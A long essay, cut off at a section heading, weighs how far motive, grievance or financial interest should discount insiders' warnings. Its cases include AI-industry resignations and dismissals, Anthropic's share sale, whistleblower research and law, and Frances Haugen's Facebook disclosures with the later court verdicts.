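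Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Asianet Newsable noted that a slowdown could save it billions in training costs but might let rivals catch up. In the week of Coxon's resignation, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported estimates valuing the company at up to about $2 trillion. Prospective buyers still gave that figure as their upper estimate in early October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. They lowered it to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances later that month, and lowered it again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. This sequence doesn't suggest that September's warnings moved the price much either way, but so much else happened that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

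Anthropic's flotation on 19 November was the largest in history. The company sold shares for $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17. Its seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion, but they kept most of a stake worth roughly $150 billion, so they still had a financial interest in the share price.

*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of AI. The disclosure carries some weight, because a company can face lawsuits if it leaves a serious risk out of a prospectus. But it isn't a strong warning, because lawyers have every reason to list remote risks, and few investors sue over one that never materialised.

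Less than two weeks after he had sold shares, Amodei published the second part of his essay. It asked for stricter rules, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a government power to block the training of dangerous models inside companies. If he had been warning people mainly to sell the shares, he might have been expected to stop by then. Critics who suspect him of seeking regulatory advantage can explain the second part more easily than those who suspect advertising, because a listed company still has rivals.

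Altman, by contrast, told *Fortune* in September that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of worries about AI safety. Globes points out that he may only have been announcing a delay that OpenAI had already planned. Postponing a share sale is some evidence that the safety warnings aren't advertising, but the evidence is weak if the company wasn't ready to sell anyway.

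### Warnings that help a competitor

On 14 September Trump wrote that "there is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and that only China was happy about it. His vice president, JD Vance, said more cautiously that so many companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Trump was alleging that the conspiracy served a competitor, and Vance that the companies wanted regulation for their own advantage, but many people heard both remarks as the same attack on the warnings.

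A slowdown confined to American companies would help Chinese ones. That is a serious objection to the policy, but it doesn't show that China arranged the warnings or that they are false. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run *Global Times* as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, which doesn't suggest that China welcomes it. Public disapproval can be insincere too, but Amodei's continued support for limits on chip exports to China would be hard to explain if he were working for its benefit.

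OpenAI has suspected a competitor of backing its critics. In 2025 Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and now ran a rival company, xAI, was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence, to several nonprofit groups that had criticised its plans. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home and that the lawyers were asking for private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also received one. Both denied that Musk was funding their groups.

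OpenAI had some reason to ask. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was behind such groups. Payments from Musk would have weakened the groups' testimony, but would not have settled whether OpenAI's restructuring broke its promises as a charity. Demanding a critic's private messages also burdens the critic before anyone has found a link. Joshua Achiam, who led a team at OpenAI concerned with its mission, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't look good and that saying so might put his career at risk.

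Former employees met a milder version of the same suspicion. In April 2025 twelve people who had worked at OpenAI asked the court to accept a brief on Musk's side. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that its leaders had recruited staff by promising it. OpenAI replied in a press statement that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider the public good as well as profit. It added that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and xAI had the same structure.

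The remark suggested rivalry and hypocrisy. Those who had joined Anthropic did have an interest in OpenAI's difficulties, and it was fair to mention that. But Anthropic had never promised to remain under a nonprofit's control, so working there didn't conflict with asking OpenAI to keep its word. Emails and other employees could confirm what OpenAI had told its recruits. The following month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

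### The company and the employee

Most of these gains belong to companies. Critics often assume that employees share them, which is true of those who hold shares. The flotation was expected to make thousands of current and former Anthropic staff millionaires on paper, so colleagues who backed Coxon while still working there may have had a large financial stake in the company. They would gain if their warnings worked as advertising, but could lose if the warnings led to rules that slowed Anthropic's growth.

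Coxon, by contrast, gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested about two months later, according to Globes, which quotes him as saying that he had nothing more to gain from inflating the company's value. Any shares he kept from OpenAI would complicate that claim. He would make no money from Anthropic if rules protected it from its rivals, and he would benefit from a competitor's gains only if the competitor paid or hired him. He could still gain attention or a job campaigning about AI, but the theory of regulatory capture doesn't cover those personal rewards.

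A company can also benefit from a warning that it did nothing to produce. Alberto calls the timing of Amodei's essay "impeccable", partly because Coxon had just made safety a mainstream concern. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". In Yandle's theory, though, bootleggers don't need to recruit the Baptists, who would campaign for Sunday closing without them. It also seems unlikely that Anthropic planned the warning, since Coxon accused the company of irresponsibility ten weeks before it sold shares to the public. To show that Anthropic did plan it, a critic would need evidence that Coxon and the company communicated about his announcement, because Amodei could have taken advantage of the publicity either way.

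## The charge of grievance

An employee who would make no money from a warning may still want to get even with the company, perhaps after being dismissed or losing an argument. The charge of grievance fits Coxon poorly, because he left by choice and spoke well of Anthropic's safety efforts. It is more natural to suspect a grievance when someone leaves after a quarrel.

### A reason to speak or a reason to exaggerate

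A grievance can explain why someone speaks without affecting what they say. Many employees who notice a fault stay quiet to keep their jobs, and someone who has already lost theirs no longer has that reason. But a grievance can also lead the speaker to exaggerate, leave out whatever favours the company or make something up, and it bears on whether the claim is true only in those cases.

Suppose an employee has a 20 per cent chance of reporting a real fault and a 2 per cent chance of reporting an imaginary one, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 10. The company then dismisses her over something else. If losing the job only makes her readier to speak, both chances might double, to 40 and 4 per cent, and the ratio stays at 10. A listener who began with a 10 per cent estimate that something was wrong would raise it to 53 per cent whether she reported before or after the dismissal. Suppose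 she also wants revenge, which adds 10 percentage points to each chance because she might accuse the company whatever the facts. The ratio falls to 50/14, or about 3.6, and the listener's estimate rises only to 28 per cent.

The listener can't tell from evidence of her anger which of these calculations to use. Comparing what she says now with what she said before the quarrel helps more. If the accusation has grown, anger may have inflated it. If she wrote the same thing in a memo while she was still on good terms with the company, the quarrel can't have produced it.

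### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far smarter than any person. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that he and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, had been fired for allegedly leaking information, though it wasn't clear what information. They noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman five months earlier.

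Aschenbrenner gave his own version two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some colleagues and managers told him it was helpful. After a serious security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

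The following spring, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI, his team's loyalty to the company and what he did while the board was trying to remove Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* points out that he was one of very few employees who hadn't signed a letter calling for Altman's return. OpenAI searched his files and found that he had shared a document about safety and security planning with three outside researchers.

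The company called this a leak. When Aschenbrenner asked what was confidential in the document, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He answered that OpenAI had already published a four-year planning horizon, that staff often asked outsiders for this kind of feedback, and that he had removed a sensitive reference before sharing the document. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming, because at first he couldn't remember whom he had sent it to. He says OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning if he had not already been given one over the memo.

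OpenAI has said much less. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Nobody disputes that he raised security concerns, but there is disagreement over whether the memo helped turn a breach of confidentiality into a dismissal. The written warning and the lawyer's notes might settle that, but neither is public.

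Part of his story is hard to fit with the company's. He told Patel that the security incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo. The Times connected his remark with a break-in in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. Executives told staff about it that April. CryptoSlate quotes Bourgeois as saying that OpenAI had dealt with that break-in and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. So he must have meant a different incident, learned of this one late, or got the order wrong. Any mistake could be an honest lapse of memory, but listeners should be a little more careful with details for which he is the only public source, such as what human resources told him.

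His dismissal can't have caused the memo, which he wrote months earlier. His feelings about OpenAI also have no bearing on whether the break-in happened, and Bourgeois confirmed that it did. The break-in supports his general worry about security more than his specific fear about model weights, because the hacker read staff discussions but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright, as its report acknowledged, so a reader who judged the story by motive alone could have rejected the newspaper's evidence as well as his.

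Some colleagues found Aschenbrenner difficult. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, Goldman (2025) quotes a current OpenAI researcher who was alarmed by his willingness to annoy senior people, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired his readiness to take responsibility for neglected work. Several researchers described a holiday party at which Aschenbrenner supposedly told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two people said they overheard him. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny it, and the dismissal was unrelated. If the story is true, it makes the accusation of leaking more believable, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's security was weak. Aschenbrenner admitted to Patel that he hadn't always been diplomatic, and said it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to part with him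 because they disagreed.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI was close and that the United States should take the security of its AI more seriously. He started a hedge fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Some former colleagues suspected that he had been planning the fund while still at OpenAI. If so, a wish to attract investors would explain the essay better than anger at OpenAI would. The fund makes money when AI companies and their suppliers grow, so he has an interest in saying that AI will soon be very powerful. But neither anger nor a wish to attract investors easily explains why he privately told OpenAI's board that the company's secrets were not safe.

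### Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She and several colleagues had written a paper, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), about the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and biases. She and Google both say that her departure followed a dispute over the paper (Fortune, 2020), but they disagree about nearly everything that happened next.

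Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints an email that Gebru sent to an internal group for women and their allies, and one in which Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave staff the company's version. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, had sent it to more than 30 researchers and had heard nothing of substance from those teams for two months. A week before her holiday, a meeting appeared in her calendar at about two and a half hours' notice, and there her manager's manager ordered her to retract the paper by 27 November. She could not find out who had reviewed it, and her manager would only read her the comments aloud from a confidential document.

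Dean wrote that the team shared the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers found that it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then demanded, among other things, the names of everyone he and a colleague had consulted about the paper, and said that otherwise she would leave Google and "work on an end date". He called this a resignation.

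Gebru denied that she had resigned. She said she had "asked for simple conditions first" and would discuss them after her holiday, according to Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*. The Next Web (2020) confirms that she acknowledged setting conditions and offering to work out a last date. Business Insider also printed the email that ended her employment, as she quoted it. In it, Google rejected two of her conditions and accepted her resignation, but said her employment should end "faster than your email reflects" because her message to the women's group was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

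Each side can find support in that email. Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her terms, and Google refused them. But she had not set a date, and Google made her departure effective that same day, in response to a different email. Lawyers could argue over whether she resigned or was dismissed, but either way she didn't leave when or how she had proposed.

She was angry with Google before the dispute over the paper. In the same email she complained that colleagues had harassed her after earlier posts to the group, and recalled that lawyers she and a colleague had hired had threatened to sue the company. A critic could therefore say that the grievance came before the warning, although her complaints were about how Google treated women and Black employees and the paper was about language models. Her anger also has no bearing on whether Dean's objections to the paper were right,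 since anyone can compare the paper with the research he said it had ignored.

Her charge that Google silenced her is harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on what the reviewers wrote and on whether Google enforced the two-week rule against other people. NDTV (2020) reports that more than 1,200 Google employees signed a letter calling the affair "unprecedented research censorship". Many of them would have known how the company had handled their own papers, but few could have read the confidential comments on hers.

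### More recent dismissals

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots, until the company dismissed him in September 2025. He sued in November. According to OODA Loop, his lawyers say the dismissal came days after he made his "most direct and documented safety complaints", including a warning that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He alleges that the company had already rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure AI says it fired him for poor performance and will fight the case, The Rundown reports.

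Gruendel's allegations are unusually easy to test compared with those in other AI cases since 2025. He says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door. An engineer can inspect the door and measure the force of the robot's arm, and the results won't depend on how well Gruendel did his job. The court will still have to examine his performance to determine why Figure AI dismissed him.

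Devin Kim's complaint against xAI is closer to Coxon's warning but harder to verify. NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* describes the lawsuit he filed in June 2026. He says he repeatedly complained that neglecting safety in the chatbot Grok "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law, possibly by helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, ignored Elon Musk's instructions on safety testing and fired Kim just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. xAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

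Kim filed his lawsuit three days before xAI's parent company, SpaceX, was due to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could do it the most harm. That is a fair reason to suspect that he timed the suit, but someone with a true complaint would have had the same reason to file then. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) notes that people had meanwhile used Grok to make fake undressed images of others on a large scale, causing an international outcry. This suggests that Grok's safeguards were weak, as Kim says he had warned. But he described those warnings in a lawsuit filed after the outcry, so anyone judging his account would want to see what he wrote at the time.

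Outsiders sometimes have almost no evidence for judging a dispute between an insider and a company. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company alleged that she had discriminated against a male colleague and said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Landymore, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, quotes her as calling the allegation "absolutely false". People can assess her objection without settling that dispute, because whether a chatbot should produce sexual content doesn't depend on how she treated a colleague.

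### Complaint first or grievance first

In most of these cases the employee complained while still employed, lost the job and then went public. By then the employee had a grievance, and anyone who noticed only the public statement could mistake the grievance for the reason behind it. A company that retaliates against a complaint can therefore make the complaint easier to discount. Even a company that fires the employee for honest reasons gains this advantage.

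An employee who expects to lose their job might file a safety complaint so that the dismissal will look like retaliation. The employee and the company might also each be right about the other's faults. If the complaint came before the dismissal, the dismissal didn't cause it, but that doesn't prove that the complaint caused the dismissal.

Independent records help establish the dates. Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports that, according to his lawsuit, Meta fired him less than two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had reported the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and one month after he told Meta about a retaliation complaint to the Department of Labor. Government agencies record when complaints arrive,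 so neither Baig nor Meta could change the filing dates.

Performance reviews from before the first complaint are useful too. Aschenbrenner told Patel OpenAI had promoted him a few months before it fired him, and Kim says xAI gave him a leadership role within months of hiring him. Neither promotion rules out a later problem, but a company that alleges long-standing incompetence has to explain why it promoted the person.

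A court might also ask how the company treated someone who did the same thing without complaining. Izmailov is an obvious comparison for Aschenbrenner because OpenAI fired both men over alleged leaks. If Izmailov had shared something similar and never written to the board, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI would have fired Aschenbrenner even without the memo. But nobody has said publicly what Izmailov shared, and he had also spent time on the safety team, so the comparison doesn't yet favour either side.

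### Who reports wrongdoing and what it costs them

The management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli spent decades testing the stereotype that whistleblowers are failing or embittered workers, often with large surveys of US government employees. *Whistle-Blowing: Myth and Reality* (1996), their review of the evidence, found little support for it. Compared with colleagues who saw wrongdoing and said nothing, those who reported it tended to have better jobs and good records at work. Grievance is therefore a weak first guess about why someone reports wrongdoing, but these findings are averages, and any particular whistleblower may still be incompetent or vindictive.

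Near and Miceli also found that retaliation was common but far from universal. Among federal employees who had reported wrongdoing and whose employer knew who they were, the share who said they had faced retaliation rose from about one in six in 1980 to more than a third in 1992.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, gives a much higher figure. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 per cent said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties as a result.

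Selection probably explains much of the difference. The surveys asked ordinary employees, including people who had told a supervisor about a small problem and gone back to work. The fraud study covered only serious cases that became public, and only employees whose names were known. Suppose 1,000 people complain inside their companies and 200 of them suffer retaliation. Half of those 200 go public, because they are angry or have nothing left to lose, but only 20 of the other 800 do. The public hears from 120 people, 100 of whom (83 per cent) suffered retaliation, compared with 20 per cent of everyone who complained. The numbers are invented, but they show why the insiders the public hears from are likely to have grievances even if most people who complain do not.

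Neither kind of research shows how often aggrieved employees are wrong, which a listener would need to know to decide how far to discount what they say. Dyck and his colleagues built their sample from shareholder lawsuits and left out those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for small sums, so most false accusations would never have entered it. The government surveys relied on employees' own descriptions of what they had seen.

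### Motive in whistleblower law

Legislators have had to decide whether an employee with a grudge deserves protection from retaliation. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protected most disclosures only if the employee made them "in good faith". In 2004 the Court of Appeal heard the case of Mrs Street, an administrator at the Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre who had accused her manager of fraud. An employment tribunal had accepted that she believed her allegations, but found that she made them mainly out of personal antagonism towards him. The court agreed that this was not good faith, so the Act did not protect her.

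This gave employers a reason to investigate the complainant instead of the complaint. It could also deter employees from coming forward, since most people who have watched a manager break the rules feel some hostility towards him. Janet Smith, the judge who led the public inquiry into the murders by the doctor Harold Shipman, recommended dropping the requirement in the same year, because the public needs to hear about a danger even from someone with mixed motives. Parliament followed her advice in 2013 and removed good faith from the test for protection, though a lack of it can still reduce the employee's compensation.

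Legislators elsewhere have gone further:

| Law | What the employee must reasonably believe | Effect of a bad motive |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2013 reform | The information tends to show wrongdoing, and disclosing it is in the public interest | A tribunal can reduce compensation by up to 25 per cent |
| US Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act, 2012 (federal employees) | The information is evidence of lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, among other things | None: motive does not exclude a disclosure |
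| EU whistleblower directive, 2019 | The information was true at the time of the report | None: motive is irrelevant to protection |
| California's SB 53, 2025 (developers of the most advanced AI) | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or the company has broken the act | None in the test for protection |

Under the EU directive, once employees show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had other good grounds for its actions. Employees who knowingly make false reports can face penalties. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

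Employees of AI companies wanted new rules partly because older ones mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worries these employees is legal. Transformer reports that a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger protection in June 2024, saying many of them feared retaliation. California's law partly meets that demand, since a danger can qualify even if the company has broken no rule. It took effect in January 2026, months after Figure AI and xAI dismissed Gruendel and Kim. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for employees who believe "in good faith" that there is such a danger. "Good faith" here means that the employee honestly believes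 it, not that they feel goodwill towards the company.

These laws govern whether an employer may punish someone for speaking. Wrongly allowing punishment can silence people who have seen something dangerous, so it makes sense to protect employees who are mistaken but had reasonable grounds. A listener deciding whether to believe the report faces a different risk, that of acting on something false. Courts also treat protection and credibility as separate questions. Even where employees can't lose their protection because of their motive, an employer's lawyer can still cross-examine them about a grudge to test whether their account is honest.

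A true statement can also go unprotected. Coxon posted his warning publicly on X, not to a regulator or a manager, so California's law would not have protected the thread itself, however accurate it was. The law could have fully protected an employee who sent the attorney general a reasonable but mistaken report.

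## Frances Haugen and other technology whistleblowers

Listeners have to take much less on trust when an employee brings documents. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed tens of thousands of pages in 2021. The company, which renamed itself Meta that October, responded partly by questioning her experience, and other critics asked who was paying for her campaign. Five years later, we can use court verdicts to judge how much those objections mattered.

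### The Facebook documents

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 after working at Google, Pinterest and Yelp. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the official record of her testimony, she took the job because someone close to her had become radicalised online. She worked on political misinformation and later counterespionage. After the 2020 election, Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity team and moved the staff elsewhere in the company. Haugen said this convinced her that change would have to come from outside.

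That December she met Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, on a hiking trail in Oakland. She collected research reports and presentations from the company's internal network, including material from teams she had never worked on. The *Journal* began publishing its series on 13 September 2021. The best-known article was about Instagram, which Facebook owns, and quoted a slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Haugen revealed her identity on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

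Haugen told the senators that Facebook's products harm children and that the company had misled the public about its own research. Facebook ranked posts partly by "downstream MSI", a prediction of how much reaction a post would cause as people passed it on. Its researchers had linked this measure to the spread of hate speech and misinformation. She also said that in April 2020 Mark Zuckerberg declined to remove it even in countries at risk of violence if doing so would reduce engagement.

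Haugen had read the minutes of that decision, but they gave no reason for it. She and Horwitz guessed that Facebook kept the measure because staff bonuses depended on it, and she told the committee that this was only their interpretation. A listener could therefore accept her evidence about what Zuckerberg decided without accepting her theory about his reasons.

### Publicity and funding

Haugen had professional help. *Top Democratic Operative Bill Burton Advising Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), in the conservative Free Beacon, reported that Burton, a former Obama aide, was working on her campaign. Politico then reported that she had financial support from Pierre Omidyar, the eBay founder and critic of large technology companies. According to The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, which summarises the Politico report, Omidyar's organisation Luminate handled her press and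 government relations in Europe. He had also given $150,000 the year before to Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that supplied her lawyers.

The *Journal*'s editorial page accused her of wanting to censor political speech and pointed to Burton's role, even though the paper's own reporters had broken the story. Greenwald made a similar argument about Omidyar's money in *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*.

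Most of this help arrived too late to explain the leak. Haugen's lawyer Lawrence Lessig said he brought Burton in during September 2021, when the *Journal* was already at work, and Omidyar's groups began working with her in October, according to a *New York Times* column by Ben Smith, reprinted by Deccan Herald as *Inside the big Facebook leak*. Haugen told Smith she had her own money, partly from cryptocurrency, and took only travel and similar expenses from Omidyar-backed groups. Smith found no sign of a hidden sponsor. Much of this account comes from her own side, but the Instagram slide was two years old, so nobody who helped her in 2021 could have influenced what Facebook's researchers wrote on it.

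Her advisers could influence which documents the public noticed. After the *Journal* series, she offered redacted copies to a group that grew to 17 other American news outlets, on condition that they all wait until an agreed date to publish. Before they published, a Facebook executive suggested that this could be an orchestrated campaign. The release was clearly organised, and this drew more attention to the documents without changing their contents.

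### What she had worked on

During the hearing, a Facebook spokesperson wrote on Twitter that Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram. Lena Pietsch, the company's director of policy communications, added that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Fox Business' *Facebook fires back after whistleblower claims* also quotes Pietsch as saying that Haugen said more than six times in her testimony that she had not worked on the subject in question.

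Fortune's *Whistleblowers run Silicon Valley now* (2021) accepts that Haugen had not worked on child safety, but points out that the reports came from people who had. Her job therefore had little bearing on their findings. Her job mattered more when she answered from general knowledge. She told senators that she had not worked directly on Facebook's data retention or its system for approving adverts, and her answers on those subjects deserve less weight. Her admission also helped listeners tell which of her claims she could support.

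Haugen did have direct knowledge of some matters. She testified, for example, that her counterespionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about. The company's staffing records could confirm or refute that, whether or not she had ever met a senior executive.

Samidh Chakrabarti, who founded the Civic Integrity team, had the seniority that Haugen lacked. According to Vice's *Facebook is trying to delegitimize and discredit Frances Haugen*, he replied to Pietsch's statement by pointing out that he had spent more than six years at Facebook, managed many people and led meetings with top executives. He thought Haugen's views on regulating algorithms and opening up research were worth debating. His support shows that her opinions weren't simply the result of inexperience, though not that she was right about Instagram. The same objection applies to the complaint that Coxon was too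 junior.

### What the Instagram surveys measured

Facebook had better arguments about the research itself. The company's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), pointed out in a reply, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who had already reported problems with body image. On each of the other 11 problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram made things better than said it made things worse. The table gives some of her figures, as percentages of the girls who reported each problem. The last figures for body image and suicidal thoughts are 100 minus the other answers.

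| Problem | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22 | 45.5 | 32.5 |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38 | 49 | 13 |
| Loneliness | 51 | 36 | 13 |
| Anxiety | 40 | 48 | 12 |
| Sadness | 57 | 34 | 9 |

The samples were also small. NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) reports that the widely repeated figure on body image came from 150 girls, so about 50 said Instagram made them feel worse. If those 150 had been a random sample of girls with body-image problems, the true share who felt worse would probably have been between 26 and 41 per cent. That range is wide, but even 26 per cent would be a lot of girls. More seriously, Facebook had not designed the research to represent teenagers in general.

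The *Journal* had also reported that 13 per cent of British and 6 per cent of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. NPR found that these were 16 people out of more than 2,500 surveyed, or about 0.6 per cent. At the hearing Senator Amy Klobuchar said that more than 13 per cent of teenage girls thought Instagram had made their suicidal thoughts worse. She didn't say that the figure covered only girls who already had such thoughts, so it sounded as if it applied to about one in eight of all teenage girls.

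None of the research measured whether Instagram caused these problems. Facebook wrote in its notes on *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* that the method was unsuitable for judging causal claims. The psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR that most teenagers, when asked, say their phones or social media harm them, but that objective measures show little or no connection. Her own study of 2,100 young people found no link with several measures of distress, apart from a small increase in behaviour problems.

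This objection also weakens Facebook's defence. If girls can't reliably tell whether Instagram worsened their body image, they can't reliably tell whether it relieved their loneliness either, so the company couldn't dismiss their answer about body image and rely on the other 11.

NPR disclosed that Facebook was one of its financial supporters and that the reporter's husband worked there. But the number of girls in the survey came from notes Facebook had published, so readers didn't have to trust the reporter for it.

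Haugen's accusation that Facebook misled the public depends on what executives said about the research. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that social apps could have positive effects on mental health, according to the *Journal* article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021). His statement fits the favourable answers in the table but leaves out the unfavourable ones. Facebook had also not released its research to academics or lawmakers who asked for it, according to the same article. After the series, the company published two sets of slides, but Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had still not shared other studies that Haugen gave the committee.

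Haugen also testified that Facebook caught only 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech while its sales staff assured advertisers that it removed all the hate speech it found. Both could be true if Facebook failed to find most of it. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, replied that the better measure was how often people saw hate speech, which he put at about 5 in every 10,000 views. Facebook also told *60 Minutes* that it had invested heavily in people and technology to keep the platform safe (CBS News, *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*). That investment doesn't show that the measures worked. Rosen's figure is a relevant reply, but outsiders would need Facebook's data to check it.

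### Verdicts and a settlement

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reports a penalty of $375 million. State investigators had posed as children online, and jurors also examined internal correspondence, so the state's case didn't depend on Haugen's choice of documents. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to address the harm, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026).

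The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury blamed Meta and Google for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that jurors awarded her $6 million and made Meta responsible for 70 per cent of it. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta argued that nobody can attribute teenagers' mental health to a single app.

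Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* traces the evidence against the companies partly to Haugen's documents and partly to files that the woman's lawyers obtained through the court. One file from the lawsuit described a plan to bring children to the platform as "tweens". The lawyers weren't limited to what Haugen had copied, and Meta could show jurors more favourable documents, so the verdict is stronger evidence than the leak alone. But the jury was deciding what had happened to one woman, and she could have been seriously harmed even if the average teenager isn't.

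Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true, although a company facing a weak case would normally pay much less. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that a jury found Meta had lied wilfully 26 times, about subjects including hate speech and misinformation. Meta was ordered to pay US$25 billion, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026). The verdict resembles Haugen's accusation, but the jury could have reached it from entirely different evidence.

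### Sophie Zhang

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, looked for fake accounts and fake "likes" at Facebook until the company dismissed her in September 2020. On her last day she posted a long memo to colleagues, which BuzzFeed News obtained. She wrote that governments and political parties were using fake accounts and pages to mislead or harass their own citizens, and that Facebook was slow to stop them. In April 2021 she repeated this under her own name in the *Guardian*, whose reporters had seen internal documents.

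Officially, Facebook dismissed Zhang for poor performance. She says she spent much of her time on political cases outside her assigned job, so the complaint may have been genuine. Facebook nevertheless confirmed in its own announcements that two of the networks existed. In July 2019 it removed one that it linked to people who managed social media for the Honduran government, and in October 2020 it removed another that it linked to the youth wing of Azerbaijan's ruling party.

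Zhang said she had reported these networks about 11 and 14 months before Facebook removed them. The company rejected her description of its priorities, and Rosen said much of what she had found was fake likes, which Facebook routinely removed. The announcements don't settle that disagreement. To judge whether 14 months was too long, an outsider would need to know what else the investigators were working on.

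### Peiter Zatko

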